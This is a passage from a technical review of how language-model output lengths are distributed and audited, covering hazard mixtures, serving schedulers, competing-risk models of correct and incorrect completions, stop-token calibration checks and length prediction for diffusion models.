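The population hazard falls by more than three quarters in 200 tokens. A general rule, exact in continuous time, separates this effect from real changes within responses:

change in population hazard = average change within the running responses − variance of their hazards.

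In this example the first term is always zero. At the start the variance is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081, and the population hazard falls by about that much at the first token. Mixing can only lower the population hazard, so a rise in it shows that hazards rise within responses.

The rule also helps explain a result that seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues. Xiang and colleagues studied 3.54 billion requests to 12 models and found that, with one exception, exponential curves fitted the output lengths of their language workloads very well. They concluded that the length so far doesn't help predict how much is left. That may be true when nothing else is known about a request. But the requests in such a pool differ greatly, and those differences push the population hazard down. If the population hazard is still flat, hazards within requests must rise on average to offset this. So pooled lengths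 can look exponential even if an exponential curve fits few individual prompts. The pool also changes over time. In one workload, the average output length shifted by a factor of up to 1.46 within a day.

Zheng and colleagues extend the idea of a mixture from two hazards to a whole range. They assume that each response has its own constant stopping rate p, and that for small p the density of these rates is about c × p^(α−1), where c and α are positive constants. A response with rate p gets past n tokens with probability (1 − p)^n. Averaging over all rates gives, for large n,

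P(L > n) ≈ c × Γ(α) / n^α,

where Γ(α), the gamma function, is just another constant here. To get past n tokens, a response normally needs a rate of around 1/n or less, and the share of responses with such low rates shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α. This is a power law, which falls much more slowly than an exponential. If α is 1, doubling the length halves the share still running. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares that share, so 10% becomes 1%.

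If the rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of outputs still running after n tokens is exactly 1/(n + 1). That is also the survival function of Du and colleagues' second network, in which every output stops at token t with probability 1/(t + 1). The stopping probability falls as an output gets longer in the network, while each output in the mixture has a constant one. Because the two models produce the same distribution of lengths, even unlimited data on lengths couldn't distinguish them.

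The assumption of a constant rate is doubtful. Zheng and colleagues argue that early choices largely decide whether a response will be brief or long-winded. Yet they justify low rates with the example of a model writing structured data, which almost never stops between an opening brace and its closing brace. The rate is presumably much higher after the closing brace, so it isn't constant. Their measurements also count against the assumption. Any mixture of constant hazards has a standard deviation at least about as large as its mean, but for code and other structured output the standard deviation averaged 0.87 times the mean.

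The theorem and the fitted curve also describe different tails. The log-t tail falls even more slowly than a power law and has an infinite mean, so Zheng and colleagues have to apply the token cap before they can calculate an expected length. Under plain sampling, a transformer's stopping probability has a positive floor, so its survival function must eventually fall at least exponentially. Neither tail can therefore continue forever, and at best both describe the lengths that people observe.

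Generating many responses to the same prompt removes the differences between prompts, but the model may still answer in different ways. It might refuse a request in one sentence half of the time and write an essay the other half. *ServeCast* (2026), a method for predicting the speed of model servers, draws output lengths from a mixture of branches, each with its own mean length and number of phases. The hazard within a branch rises because a response that has to pass through several phases is unlikely to stop early, while the mixing of branches pulls the population hazard down.

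### Length distributions in scheduling

For scheduling, it doesn't matter why the hazard falls. If a server handles requests in order of arrival, short ones may have to wait behind a very long one, so operators want to run the short ones first. To do that, they need to forecast the remaining length, and they can use the population hazard for similar requests whether or not the hazard of any single response has changed.

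Zheng and colleagues trained a small language model to read a prompt and predict the two parameters of its log-t curve. Each request's score is its expected length under the cap plus a penalty for the average length of the longest 10% of outcomes, and the scheduler serves the request with the lowest score first. The penalty grows when the queue is long. At 100 requests per second, users waited an average of 0.67 seconds per output token, compared with 1.55 seconds under the best competing method and more than 3 seconds when requests were served in order of arrival. Leaving out the penalty raised the wait only to 0.75 seconds, while replacing the log-t curve with a log-normal one raised it to 1.63. The log-normal comparison is better evidence for the log-t curve than the lenient test of fit, since it shows that the choice of curve affects how long users wait.

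Some schedulers also interrupt running responses. A classical rule for this is the Gittins index. To compute it for a job, the scheduler divides the chance of finishing within a given stretch of further work by the expected time spent, then takes the highest value over all possible stretches. *Efficient Serving of LLM Applications with Probabilistic Demand Modeling* (2025) applies the index to applications built on language models, because ranking them by mean demand alone can put the wrong one first.

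Ni and Tripathi (2026) explain in *Queuing for Inference* that if the hazard falls with length, the index is the hazard at the current length. The longer a response has run, the lower its priority. If the hazard is constant, all responses have equal priority and interrupting them gains nothing. The disagreement between exponential and heavy-tailed fits therefore affects how a server should schedule responses.

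Interrupting a response also adds overhead, because a running response occupies memory that grows with every token, and the server has to move or rebuild that memory when it resumes the response. Ni and Tripathi show that the classical rule fails once this overhead is included. If two unfinished responses have reached the same length and the hazard is falling, the hazard of whichever one runs next immediately falls below the other's. A server following the rule therefore switches between them endlessly, and the overhead grows without limit. They propose interrupting a response only when it reaches one of a few fixed lengths. Their analysis assumes a server that handles one request at a time, whereas real servers process many together.

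### Correct and incorrect endings as competing events

All the models so far treat one ending like another. Jiang and colleagues' model, called CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning), distinguishes correct completions from incorrect ones. Each kind has its own hazard, the rate at which responses still running end in that way. Let h₁ be the hazard of correct completion and h₂ that of incorrect completion, and measure length s as a fraction of the cap, so that s = 1 at the cap. Then

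S(s) = exp(−∫₀ˢ [h₁(u) + h₂(u)] du),

F₁(s) = ∫₀ˢ S(u) × h₁(u) du.

F₁(s) is the probability that a response has finished correctly by length s. The same formula with h₂ gives F₂(s), the probability that it has finished incorrectly by then. At any length, F₁ + F₂ + S = 1, because every response has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished.

Studying correct completions alone, with wrong answers treated as censored, is simpler but overestimates the share of responses that end correctly. Suppose the hazard of correct completion is always three times that of incorrect completion. Three quarters of responses will then end correctly, but the Kaplan-Meier estimate of that share will converge on 100%, because censoring treats the wrong answers as responses that would have gone on to finish correctly if nothing had interrupted them.

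Jiang and colleagues fitted the model to 278,700 responses. These come from 2,787 competition mathematics problems, ten model configurations and ten responses per problem and configuration. Half of the problems served for fitting and half for evaluation. The cap of 4,096 tokens cut off 9,523 responses, or 3.4%. For completion type k and configuration m, the fitted hazard is

h_k(s) = s × exp(x·β_k + α_km(s)).

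Here x is a list of ten numbers that describe the problem. Jiang and colleagues obtained them by running the problem's text through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, and keeping the directions that best separate difficulty levels and subjects. The coefficients β_k determine how these numbers raise or lower each hazard. The function α_km(s) consists of connected line segments whose slope can change at 18 set lengths, so each configuration can have its own pattern over time. A penalty discourages unnecessary changes of slope.

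The problem's features multiply each hazard by a factor that is the same at every length and for every configuration. A one-standard-deviation increase in the feature that best separates difficulty levels roughly halves the hazard of correct completion but lowers that of incorrect completion by only about 7%. On harder problems, responses that are still running are therefore slower to reach the right answer but almost as quick to reach a wrong one.

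In all ten configurations, the hazard of correct completion rises early and then falls. The hazard of incorrect completion varies more between configurations. It peaks later than the hazard of correct completion in the two Qwen2.5 configurations and stays high at long lengths in the two Qwen3 configurations. In these four and in Gemma4-31B, it eventually exceeds the hazard of correct completion, so a response that runs long enough becomes more likely to end in a wrong answer than a right one. In the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Gemma4-26B configurations, the hazard of incorrect completion stays low throughout.

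The falling hazard of correct completion may partly be the mixture effect again. Jiang and colleagues drew these curves for a problem with average features, which removes some of the differences between problems, but ten features can't capture everything that makes a problem hard. On the easiest problems, correct answers at first came sooner than the model predicted, and on the hardest they came later. The model can't reproduce this because its features scale the hazard up or down but don't move its peak.

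The raw counts show why it is useful to separate three outcomes. Each configuration below gave 13,870 responses to the evaluation problems.

| Configuration | Correct | Incorrect | Capped | Mean recorded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10,806 | 3,041 | 23 | 532 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 1,229 |
| Gemma4-31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 595 |

Qwen2.5-14B almost always fails by finishing with a wrong answer, while Qwen3.5-9B mostly fails by running out of tokens. Among finished responses, Qwen3.5-9B is slightly more accurate than Gemma4-31B, at 97.7% against 97.6%. Across all responses, however, Qwen3.5-9B finishes correctly 88.2% of the time, compared with 97.3% for Gemma4-31B. An incorrect completion isn't necessarily a premature stop. For example, the earlier response that ended with the answer 353 had worked through the whole problem.

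### How much a changing hazard improves predictions

To test whether hazards need to vary with length, Jiang and colleagues also fitted a version with constant hazards. They compared the two using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. They averaged the score over both kinds of completion and every budget up to 4,096 tokens. On the evaluation problems, the full model scored 0.0910 and the constant-hazard version 0.0939. Removing the information about the problem worsened the score more, to 0.0973.

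A 3% improvement seems small given how badly the exponential curve fitted Zheng and colleagues' lengths. The score gives equal weight to every budget, but the average recorded length was between about 530 and 1,230 tokens, depending on the configuration. At most budgets the score therefore mainly measures whether the model predicted the right outcome, and hardly measures when it came. The difference is large at short budgets. The constant-hazard version predicts that 15.8% of responses will have finished correctly within 128 tokens and the full model predicts 1.1%, while the true figure is 0.14%. A constant hazard is therefore useless for flagging suspiciously early stops, which requires good predictions in this range.

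Jiang and colleagues also predicted pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten responses to a problem is correct within a given budget. If a single response succeeds with probability p, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^10. Applying it directly to CRATER's predictions gives results that are far too high, because the chance of success varies between problems in ways CRATER doesn't capture. For example, if a language model always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half, its average p is 0.5 and the formula gives 99.9%, but the true pass@10 is 50%. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second stage that corrects the average prediction and allows p to vary around it. The table shows averages over the evaluation problems and all configurations.

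| Budget in tokens | Observed pass@10 | CRATER, direct formula | CRATER, corrected | Constant hazards, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 9.8% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| 256 | 10.5% | 40.6% | 10.3% | 21.9% |
| 512 | 51.4% | 90.1% | 52.1% | 46.4% |
| 1,024 | 83.8% | 99.3% | 84.2% | 72.7% |
| 2,048 | 93.8% | 99.8% | 92.3% | 89.2% |
| 4,096 | 95.8% | 99.9% | 93.9% | 95.2% |

Across these six budgets and one to ten attempts, the corrected CRATER predictions were off by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 6.4 for constant hazards. The constant-hazard version did better only at the full cap, where timing matters least. The correction is large, which means that the ten features leave large differences between problems unexplained. This also supports the suspicion about mixtures.

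CRATER can also help choose a model and a token budget before generation starts. With invented prices based mainly on model size, the best version cut the average cost by 53% compared with always using Gemma4-31B at the full cap of 4,096 tokens, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. When model size no longer affected the price, the savings fell to between 6% and 12%, and accuracy fell by more than the limit Jiang and colleagues had set. Most of the chosen options kept the full cap, so the savings came largely from choosing cheaper models and provide little evidence of how well CRATER predicts when a response will stop.

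CRATER's most relevant weakness for detecting runaways is that it overestimates the share of responses still unfinished at the cap and underestimates the share that end in wrong answers. It also describes nothing beyond 4,096 tokens. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that CRATER doesn't use the token probabilities a language model produces as it writes. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) showed that information about the remaining length exists inside the language model while it writes, but CRATER makes its whole forecast from the problem before the first token. If two responses from one configuration to the same problem have both reached 800 tokens, CRATER gives them the same hazard, even if one has just stated its final answer and the other is halfway through a division.

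## Checking stopping probabilities against where texts end

Unlike CRATER's forecasts, a language model's own stopping probabilities depend on the exact text so far, but they may still be inaccurate. Testing them on the model's own unaltered samples can't reveal inaccuracies, because the model is automatically calibrated against those samples. As *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) notes, such sampling produces each response with exactly the probability the model gives it, so even a model that often stops mid-sentence would pass.

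Such a test can still reveal software faults. If the model stops more or less often than its recorded probabilities imply, something has altered those probabilities before the output was produced, such as a temperature setting or a stop token missing from the configuration.

### What to compare the probabilities with

Most audits use reference endings. The texts shouldn't come from the training data, because the model may have memorised where those end.

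An auditor can also compare the recorded probabilities with outputs generated at the deployed system's temperature and truncation settings. Temperature, like truncation, can raise or lower the stopping probability. A temperature of 0.5, for example, squares every token's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the stop token has a probability of 0.3 and a single other token has the remaining 0.7, the stopping probability falls to 0.16. If seven tokens share the 0.7 equally, it rises to 0.56.

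Judgements of completeness are closest to what users care about. People or a grading model read a response up to some point and judge whether ending there would be acceptable. The share of acceptable points isn't a hazard, though, because a response can be complete after its second, third and fourth sentences but can end only once. The survival formulas apply if the auditor counts only the first acceptable point as the event.

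Another weakness of reference endings is that the model predicts them after text a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a related mismatch between the entropy (unpredictability) of a model's own text and the model's average error on human text. Earlier work had found that the two match at first, but that entropy rises as the model writes more, because errors accumulate. A model could therefore pass an audit on human-written answers and still stop in the wrong places in its own long answers.

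### The binned audit

With reference texts, the audit has five steps:

1. Collect prompts with reference texts from outside the training data, and put them in the chat format that the deployed system uses.
2. Feed in each prompt and its reference text one token at a time, whatever the model would have written instead.
3. At every position, record the total probability of all stop tokens and whether the text ended there.
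4. Group positions with similar stopping probabilities.
5. Add up the probabilities in each group to get the expected number of endings, and compare it with the observed number.

The total in step 3 matters because different models can favor different stop tokens. In an experiment in *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026), a Qwen3 base model put most of its stopping probability on an end-of-text token, while its teacher model favored an end-of-turn token. At the ends of responses, the base model gave the end-of-turn token a probability of only about 10⁻¹¹. An auditor who recorded only that token's probability would conclude that the base model almost never stops. The total should include exactly the tokens that end a response in the deployed system.

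Suppose a model assigns a stopping probability of about 0.01 to each of 50,000 positions. It predicts 500 endings, but 900 texts end at these positions. If the probabilities were right, the standard deviation of the count would be √(50,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 22, so the excess of 400 is about 18 standard deviations. Texts ended at 1.8% of these positions, so the model is a little more than half as likely to stop there as the writers were. The calculation is valid even if many positions come from the same text, because each probability already takes the preceding text into account. It would be wrong if the collection contained many near-copies of one text.

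*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) describes the same comparison for patients' predicted chances of surviving to a given date. The test squares the difference between observed and expected events in each group, divides it by the variance and adds up the results. The group above would contribute 400²/495, or about 323, compared with a typical value of about 1 for an accurate model. In a collection with hundreds of thousands of positions, even trivial errors make a model fail such a test, so the ratio of observed to expected endings is more informative than the p-value.

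A group can also contain errors in opposite directions. Suppose half of the 50,000 positions follow a paragraph break and account for 850 of the endings, while the other half account for 50. If the model predicts 250 endings for each half, it underestimates stopping by a factor of 3.4 after paragraph breaks and overestimates it by a factor of 5 elsewhere. Auditors should therefore also split positions by the preceding punctuation, the length of the text so far and the type of task.

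Stopping probabilities are better grouped by order of magnitude than into ranges of equal width. A collection of 1,000 texts with an average length of 500 tokens has 500,000 positions but only 1,000 endings, so the average stopping probability should be 0.002. Ranges of equal width, such as 0 to 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.1, would put nearly every position in the lowest group.

For the same reason, the usual summary of calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), is nearly useless here. It averages the gaps between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of positions in each group. A model that never stopped would have an ECE for stopping of only 0.002 on this collection. Many studies also compute the ECE only for the most likely token at each position, so a stop token that is rarely the most likely choice hardly affects the score. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search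 Space* (2021) uses this to explain why some translation models have a good ECE even though they overestimate the probability of inadequate outputs such as the empty string.

### Checking a whole text at once

Small errors at many positions can add up. If a model's stopping probability is 0.0005 at every token where it should be zero, the model will cut off about 39% of 1,000-token texts before their end. An error this small is easy to miss when the group of lowest stopping probabilities covers a broad range, but an auditor can find it by combining the hazards along each text.

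The model's hazards imply a survival function S for each text. *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) explains why, in continuous time, the value of S at the event (here, the end of the text) should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of the texts should end before S reaches 0.5, and a tenth should still be running when it reaches 0.1. The cumulative hazard at the end of a text equals −log S, so across texts it should follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1.

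Statisticians call the sums Cox-Snell residuals. *Using the spsurv R package for semi-parametric time-to-event analysis* (2026) demonstrates the standard check, which is to estimate the residuals' cumulative hazard with the Kaplan-Meier method and plot it against the residuals. If the model is right, the points lie close to a 45-degree line. Neuroscientists apply the same idea to nerve cell firing and call it time rescaling. Brown, Barbieri and colleagues (2001) describe how to stretch or compress time according to a model's predicted firing rate. If the model is right, the cell fires at a constant average rate of once per unit of rescaled time.

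This test can fail for language models, however, because tokens come in whole steps. Haslinger, Pipa and Brown, in *Discrete Time Rescaling Theorem* (2010), show that when a model divides time into steps, the rescaled intervals are no longer exponential, so a correct model can appear to fit badly. *Assessment of Regression Models with Discrete Outcomes Using Quasi-Empirical Residual Distribution Functions* (2019) shows the same problem for Cox-Snell residuals when the outcomes are whole numbers. The problem is especially severe for language models because their stopping probability can jump from almost zero to almost one within a token. If a perfect model gives a stopping probability of one at the proper end and zero elsewhere, its summed hazard is exactly 1 for every text, so the sums are not exponentially distributed.

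When the stopping probabilities are added up within each text, the sums should still average 1 across texts, even though tokens are discrete. The total over all texts is the expected number of endings, and each text has one ending. Checking this average is a quick first test of the probabilities.

Haslinger and colleagues offer two remedies. An auditor can simulate outcomes from the model to learn what distribution to expect, or use a formula that corrects for the steps. For a text that ends at token L, such a correction can take the form

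u = S(L − 1) × (1 − r × q(L)),

where q(L) is the stopping probability at the ending, S(L − 1) is the product of (1 − q) over all earlier tokens of that text and r is a random number between 0 and 1. The result is a random point between the predicted survival just before the ending and just after it. The distance between these two values is S(L − 1) × q(L), which is exactly the predicted probability of ending there. If the model is right, the values of u therefore fall evenly between 0 and 1.

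Suppose the model gave stopping probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 at the three places a text could have ended, and the text ended at the third. The predicted survival is 0.56 just before the ending and 0.224 just after it, so u is a random number between these. For censored cases, *Model diagnostics for censored regression via randomized survival probabilities* (2019) proposes drawing a random number between 0 and the survival probability at the cutoff.

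Haider and colleagues propose a test of evenness called D-calibration, which divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal parts and uses a chi-squared test to check whether each contains about 10% of the texts. If a model gives a stopping probability of 0.01 at every token and texts actually end at a rate of 0.018, about 17% of texts will fall in the top tenth and 1.6% in the bottom tenth. An excess at the top means that texts end sooner than the model predicts, so the model would tend to run on. It would tend to stop too soon if the excess were at the bottom.

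### What a good result can hide

A useless model can pass both checks. The earlier model that stops with probability 0.01 after every token passes if 1% of the reference texts still running end at each token, because the number of endings in each bin then matches the prediction and the values of u are spread evenly. D-calibration has this weakness by design, since a Kaplan-Meier curve can pass it while making the same prediction for every patient.

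Splitting the positions by punctuation or computing the log loss would reveal this model's flaw. Log loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to what happened. On a 100-token text, the example model's log loss for stopping is 5.6, while a model that assigns the right ending a probability of 1 scores zero.

A reference text records where one writer stopped, which may be only one of several acceptable endings. Suppose 90% of readers would accept an answer that ended after its first paragraph, but only 20% of writers ended theirs there. A model that stops at such places with probability 0.9 is badly miscalibrated against the references, even though most readers would accept its endings. One that stops with probability 0.2 is calibrated, but may only be reproducing the writers' habit of adding unnecessary paragraphs. An auditor therefore can't count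 every stop before the reference ending as premature. Someone has to judge whether the text is missing anything required.

### Stop tokens in translation

Acceptable endings differ less in translation, because the source sentence determines the content. Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, audited the calibration of six translation systems, five recurrent networks and one transformer. They fed in reference translations, grouped predicted probabilities into bins 0.05 wide, and included every token's probability at each step instead of only the highest. The calibration error ranged from 2.9 to 9.8 percentage points.

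In the translation systems with separate plots for individual tokens, the stop token was much worse calibrated than other frequent tokens. In one English-German system, the reference translation ended at only 60% of the positions with a stopping probability between 0.90 and 0.95, so stopping at all of them would have been too early 40% of the time.

The recurrent networks gave the stop token too much probability and the transformer gave it too little. The transformer was trained with label smoothing, which could explain its error. Label smoothing replaces the usual target of 1 for the correct token with 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 among the rest of the vocabulary, so the loss is lowest at a stopping probability of 0.9 even where a text is certain to end. The recurrent networks were trained with the ordinary objective, which is lowest when the probabilities are correct, so their error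 must have another cause. Kumar and Sarawagi suspect that these systems have too little information about how much of the source they have already translated.

Their correction lowers the stop token's score while the network has given little attention to parts of the source sentence, then applies a temperature that varies by token and context. This reduced the transformer's overall calibration error from 2.9 to 1.7 points, whereas a single temperature for all tokens raised it to 5.4. An English-French system with a different design was already well calibrated.

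### Why the most probable output can be empty

Another translation study, Stahlberg and Byrne's *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), seems to reveal a far worse fault. They looked for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. There are too many possible translations to list, but adding a token never raises a translation's probability, so their search could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far.

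The most probable translation was empty, with a stop token and no words, for 51.8% of the sentences and for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search with ten candidates never produced an empty translation.

A small stopping probability can win such a search because an empty translation needs only one token, while a full translation has to multiply the probabilities of all its tokens. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, give figures for German to English:

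| | Without label smoothing | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of the empty translation | −8.94 | −9.41 |
| Average log probability per token of the reference | −0.40 | −0.51 |
| Log probability of a 20-word translation | −8.0 | −10.2 |
| More probable of the two | 20-word translation | Empty translation |

With label smoothing, the empty translation has a probability of about 1 in 12,000 and the 20-word translation about 1 in 27,000. Plain sampling would almost never produce the empty one. The search selects it only because the rest of the probability is divided among a huge number of full translations. In this case, label smoothing made the empty translation slightly less probable, but it lowered the probability of the full translation by more.

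These probabilities are still too high. Shi and colleagues had removed all empty sentences from their 4.5 million training pairs. If the first-step stopping probability averaged 1 in 12,000 across those pairs, the model would predict about 370 empty translations, but the data contain none. On their 200 test sentences, it would predict only 0.016 empty translations, so a binned audit of that set couldn't detect the error.

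Shi and colleagues traced part of the error to the use of one stop token for texts of every length. Because that token is often correct at step 20, the model also gives it some probability at step 1. When they trained the model with a different stop token for each length, the log probability of an empty translation fell from −9.41 to −30.7. A search with 512 candidates then returned an empty translation for 2.5% of sentences, down from 52.5%.

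However, an empty most probable output doesn't by itself prove miscalibration. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can have one. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, but a small fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead. One of the bad outputs will be the most probable unless that fraction is below about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If the fraction is one in a trillion, a perfect model's most probable output is bad, but only about one in a trillion of its samples is.

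This argument can't explain Shi and colleagues' result, because their training data contained no empty translations, but it may well explain results for more open-ended tasks. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions and found that it was empty for 70.7% of them with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, the shares were 16% and 7.7%. Most of LLaMA's exceptions were factual questions with a single answer, where the probability isn't divided among many good responses. The most probable response was empty more often when the expected response was longer, even though the probability of an empty response stayed about the same or fell. The share of empty results is therefore a better measure of how varied the good answers are than of how often the model will stop too soon.

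### Stopping curves in medical reports

In *Not All Tokens Matter Equally*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined stopping probabilities in longer texts, using models that describe chest X-rays. They trained small add-on networks for these models and gave the stop token extra weight in the training loss because it occurs only once per report. They also plotted the average stopping probability around where the radiologist's report ended.

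Without training on the stop token, the model's stopping probability stayed low throughout. With a stop-token weight of 1, it peaked at the reference ending, and a weight of 5 made the peak higher. The table compares the lengths of one model's reports with those of the references on two collections of X-rays.

| Collection | Stop-token weight | More than 5 words too short | Within 5 words | More than 5 words too long | Average difference in words |
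|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | None | 9.1% | 9.3% | 81.6% | +23.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 1 | 9.1% | 8.0% | 82.9% | +23.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 5 | 44.8% | 23.4% | 31.8% | −5.0 |
| CheXpert Plus | None | 54.0% | 26.5% | 19.4% | −13.2 |
| CheXpert Plus | 1 | 49.5% | 27.5% | 23.0% | −11.0 |
| CheXpert Plus | 5 | 30.5% | 29.5% | 40.0% | +0.3 |

On MIMIC-CXR, the heavier weight replaced many late stops with early ones, though it also more than doubled the share of reports close to the right length. One would expect more early stops from the objective. If texts really end at a certain kind of place with probability p, and the stop token has weight w in the loss while all other tokens have weight 1, the loss is lowest at a stopping probability of

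wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With a weight of 5, a true stopping rate of 0.2 becomes a predicted rate of 0.56. Extra weight therefore makes a model less calibrated against the references because it stops too readily.

On CheXpert Plus, by contrast, the heavier weight made reports longer. The formula can't explain this. The full training objective also gave disease terms a weight of 8 and trained the model to imitate the predictions it makes with example reports in the prompt. The add-on networks affect every token, so changing one weight may alter what a report says as well as when it ends. The average difference in length fell to almost zero because early and late stops cancelled out, but the average absolute error didn't improve. It was 18.7 words per report with a weight of 1 and 19.0 with a weight of 5.

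The peaks in the curves aren't evidence of calibration, although Wu and colleagues describe the effect that way. The curves show the stopping probability near places where reports ended, but checking calibration requires measuring how often reports ended at places with a given stopping probability. A model that gave a stopping probability of 0.9 after every sentence would also have a tall peak at the reference ending, but it would usually stop after the first sentence. Reports were also capped at 128 tokens, so the results can't show how late some stops would have been. A second model, without the add-on networks, averaged 127.9 tokens per report on MIMIC-CXR, so nearly all of its reports must have reached the cap.

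Poorer calibration didn't always mean worse reports. When Wu and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 8 on CheXpert Plus, a weight of 5 gave the best score for matching the radiologists' diagnoses (43.6, compared with 37.8 for a weight of 1). But on MIMIC-CXR, a score for matching individual findings and their relations fell from 22.0 without stop-token training to 18.1 with a weight of 5. The drop is consistent with the early stops leaving out findings.

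### Few checks on chat models

Researchers have published very few calibration checks on the stop tokens of chat models. One of the closest recent studies, *When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026), concerns speech recognition. In it, a recogniser trained on example transcripts kept giving high probabilities to further words after the speech had ended. After the recogniser was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that favours the better of several sampled outputs, these probabilities dropped sharply at the end of the transcript. For utterances of up to eight tokens, the calibration error was 0.198 after GRPO, compared with 0.430 after training on examples alone. This error covers all tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about stopping.

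*When EOS Tokens Disagree* examines a chat model family, but it compares the stopping probabilities of two models with each other instead of with reference endings. The missing comparison matters because a chat model's preference training may weaken the link between its stopping probabilities and human-written endings. For models with public weights, a binned audit takes little compute, since it needs only one pass over each reference text. It is harder to find answers that the model hasn't trained on and that end where a good answer to the prompt should.

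## Predicting length from the model's own probabilities and internal states

A binned audit tests a model's stopping probability one token at a time. Researchers have also tried to forecast an answer's total length from the model's probabilities and internal states, before or during generation. A left-to-right model's stopping probabilities can't provide this forecast directly, because the probability at token 200 depends on the previous 199 tokens, which the model hasn't written yet. Masked diffusion language models, however, give a stop-token probability for every future position in one pass.

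### Filling a canvas instead of writing from left to right

A masked diffusion model starts from a canvas made up of the prompt and a fixed number of blank positions. In each pass, the network predicts a token for every blank, using the text on both sides. The decoder keeps some of these predictions and leaves the other positions blank for the next pass. During training, a random share of a text's tokens is hidden, and the network learns to restore them. Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, in *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025). Dream is another, with 7 billion.

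Someone has to choose the canvas size before generation starts. The answer is whatever comes before the first stop token. A canvas that is too short cuts off the answer, and one that is too long wastes computation because the decoder also fills the positions after that token.

### Survival-guided length control

Kobyzev and colleagues choose the canvas size separately for each prompt. They add a long row of blanks to the prompt, run the network once and record the stop token's probability p(k) at each blank k. They treat p(k) as the hazard at step k, multiply the factors 1 − p(k) to get the survival function, and sum its values to get an expected length. The decoder then generates the answer on a canvas of that length, rounded up. The method needs no training and only one extra pass.

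The table compares it with the usual canvas of 1,024 positions. BBH tests difficult reasoning, GSM8K tests grade-school maths, MATH tests competition maths, and the last two benchmarks test coding.

| Benchmark | LLaDA, seconds per answer | LLaDA, accuracy | Dream, seconds per answer | Dream, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 73 → 14 | 49.5% → 51.8% | 56.3 → 10.5 | 63.7% → 63.8% |
| GSM8K | 91 → 16 | 69.9% → 70.0% | 81.4 → 12.3 | 74.5% → 74.6% |
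| MATH | 76 → 23 | 31.6% → 31.0% | 64.5 → 16.1 | 39.6% → 39.5% |
| HumanEval | 54 → 9 | 32.3% → 33.5% | 53.0 → 16.6 | 58.0% → 59.0% |
| MBPP | 80 → 26 | 40.0% → 40.2% | 64.8 → 16.6 | 58.0% → 58.0% |

Decoding was about 3 to 7 times faster. Accuracy changed by more than its standard deviation only for LLaDA on BBH, where it improved. Instruction-tuned versions of the two models had similar speedups, and the method also beat DAEDAL on these versions. DAEDAL is an earlier technique that starts with a short canvas and lengthens it until stop tokens look likely near its end.

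The canvases were evidently long enough, but Kobyzev and colleagues measured only speed and answer accuracy, and didn't compare predicted lengths with actual ones. Answer accuracy is a weak test of the predictions because it can change little with canvas length. On GSM8K, Nie and colleagues found that LLaDA's base model scored 62.5% with 256 positions and 65.9% with 1,024. The average prediction was 278, and almost any other prediction in that range would have given similar accuracy.

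A stricter test replaced each prompt's prediction with the average for its benchmark. On BBH, where predictions varied most, accuracy fell by 3.2 points for LLaDA and 2.7 for Dream. The drops on the other benchmarks were smaller and mostly within their standard deviations. The predictions therefore contain some information about individual prompts, but a formula that ranks prompts correctly can still get their lengths wrong.

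### Why these probabilities aren't hazards

A hazard is the chance that a text ends at a given position if it hasn't ended earlier, but a blank canvas gives the network no information about whether the text has already ended. So p(k) is only the chance that position k holds a stop token, and its meaning depends on what follows the end of each text in the training data.

If stop tokens fill every position after the end, position k holds one whenever the text has ended by then, so p(k) = P(L ≤ k), the cumulative distribution of lengths. If each text has a single stop token followed by other material, p(k) = P(L = k). The hazard is P(L = k) / P(L ≥ k), which differs from both. The table shows all three when lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, counting the stop token, are equally likely.

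| Position | Hazard | p(k) with a single stop token | p(k) with stop tokens to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Expected length if read as a hazard | 2.50 | 2.73 | 2.22 |

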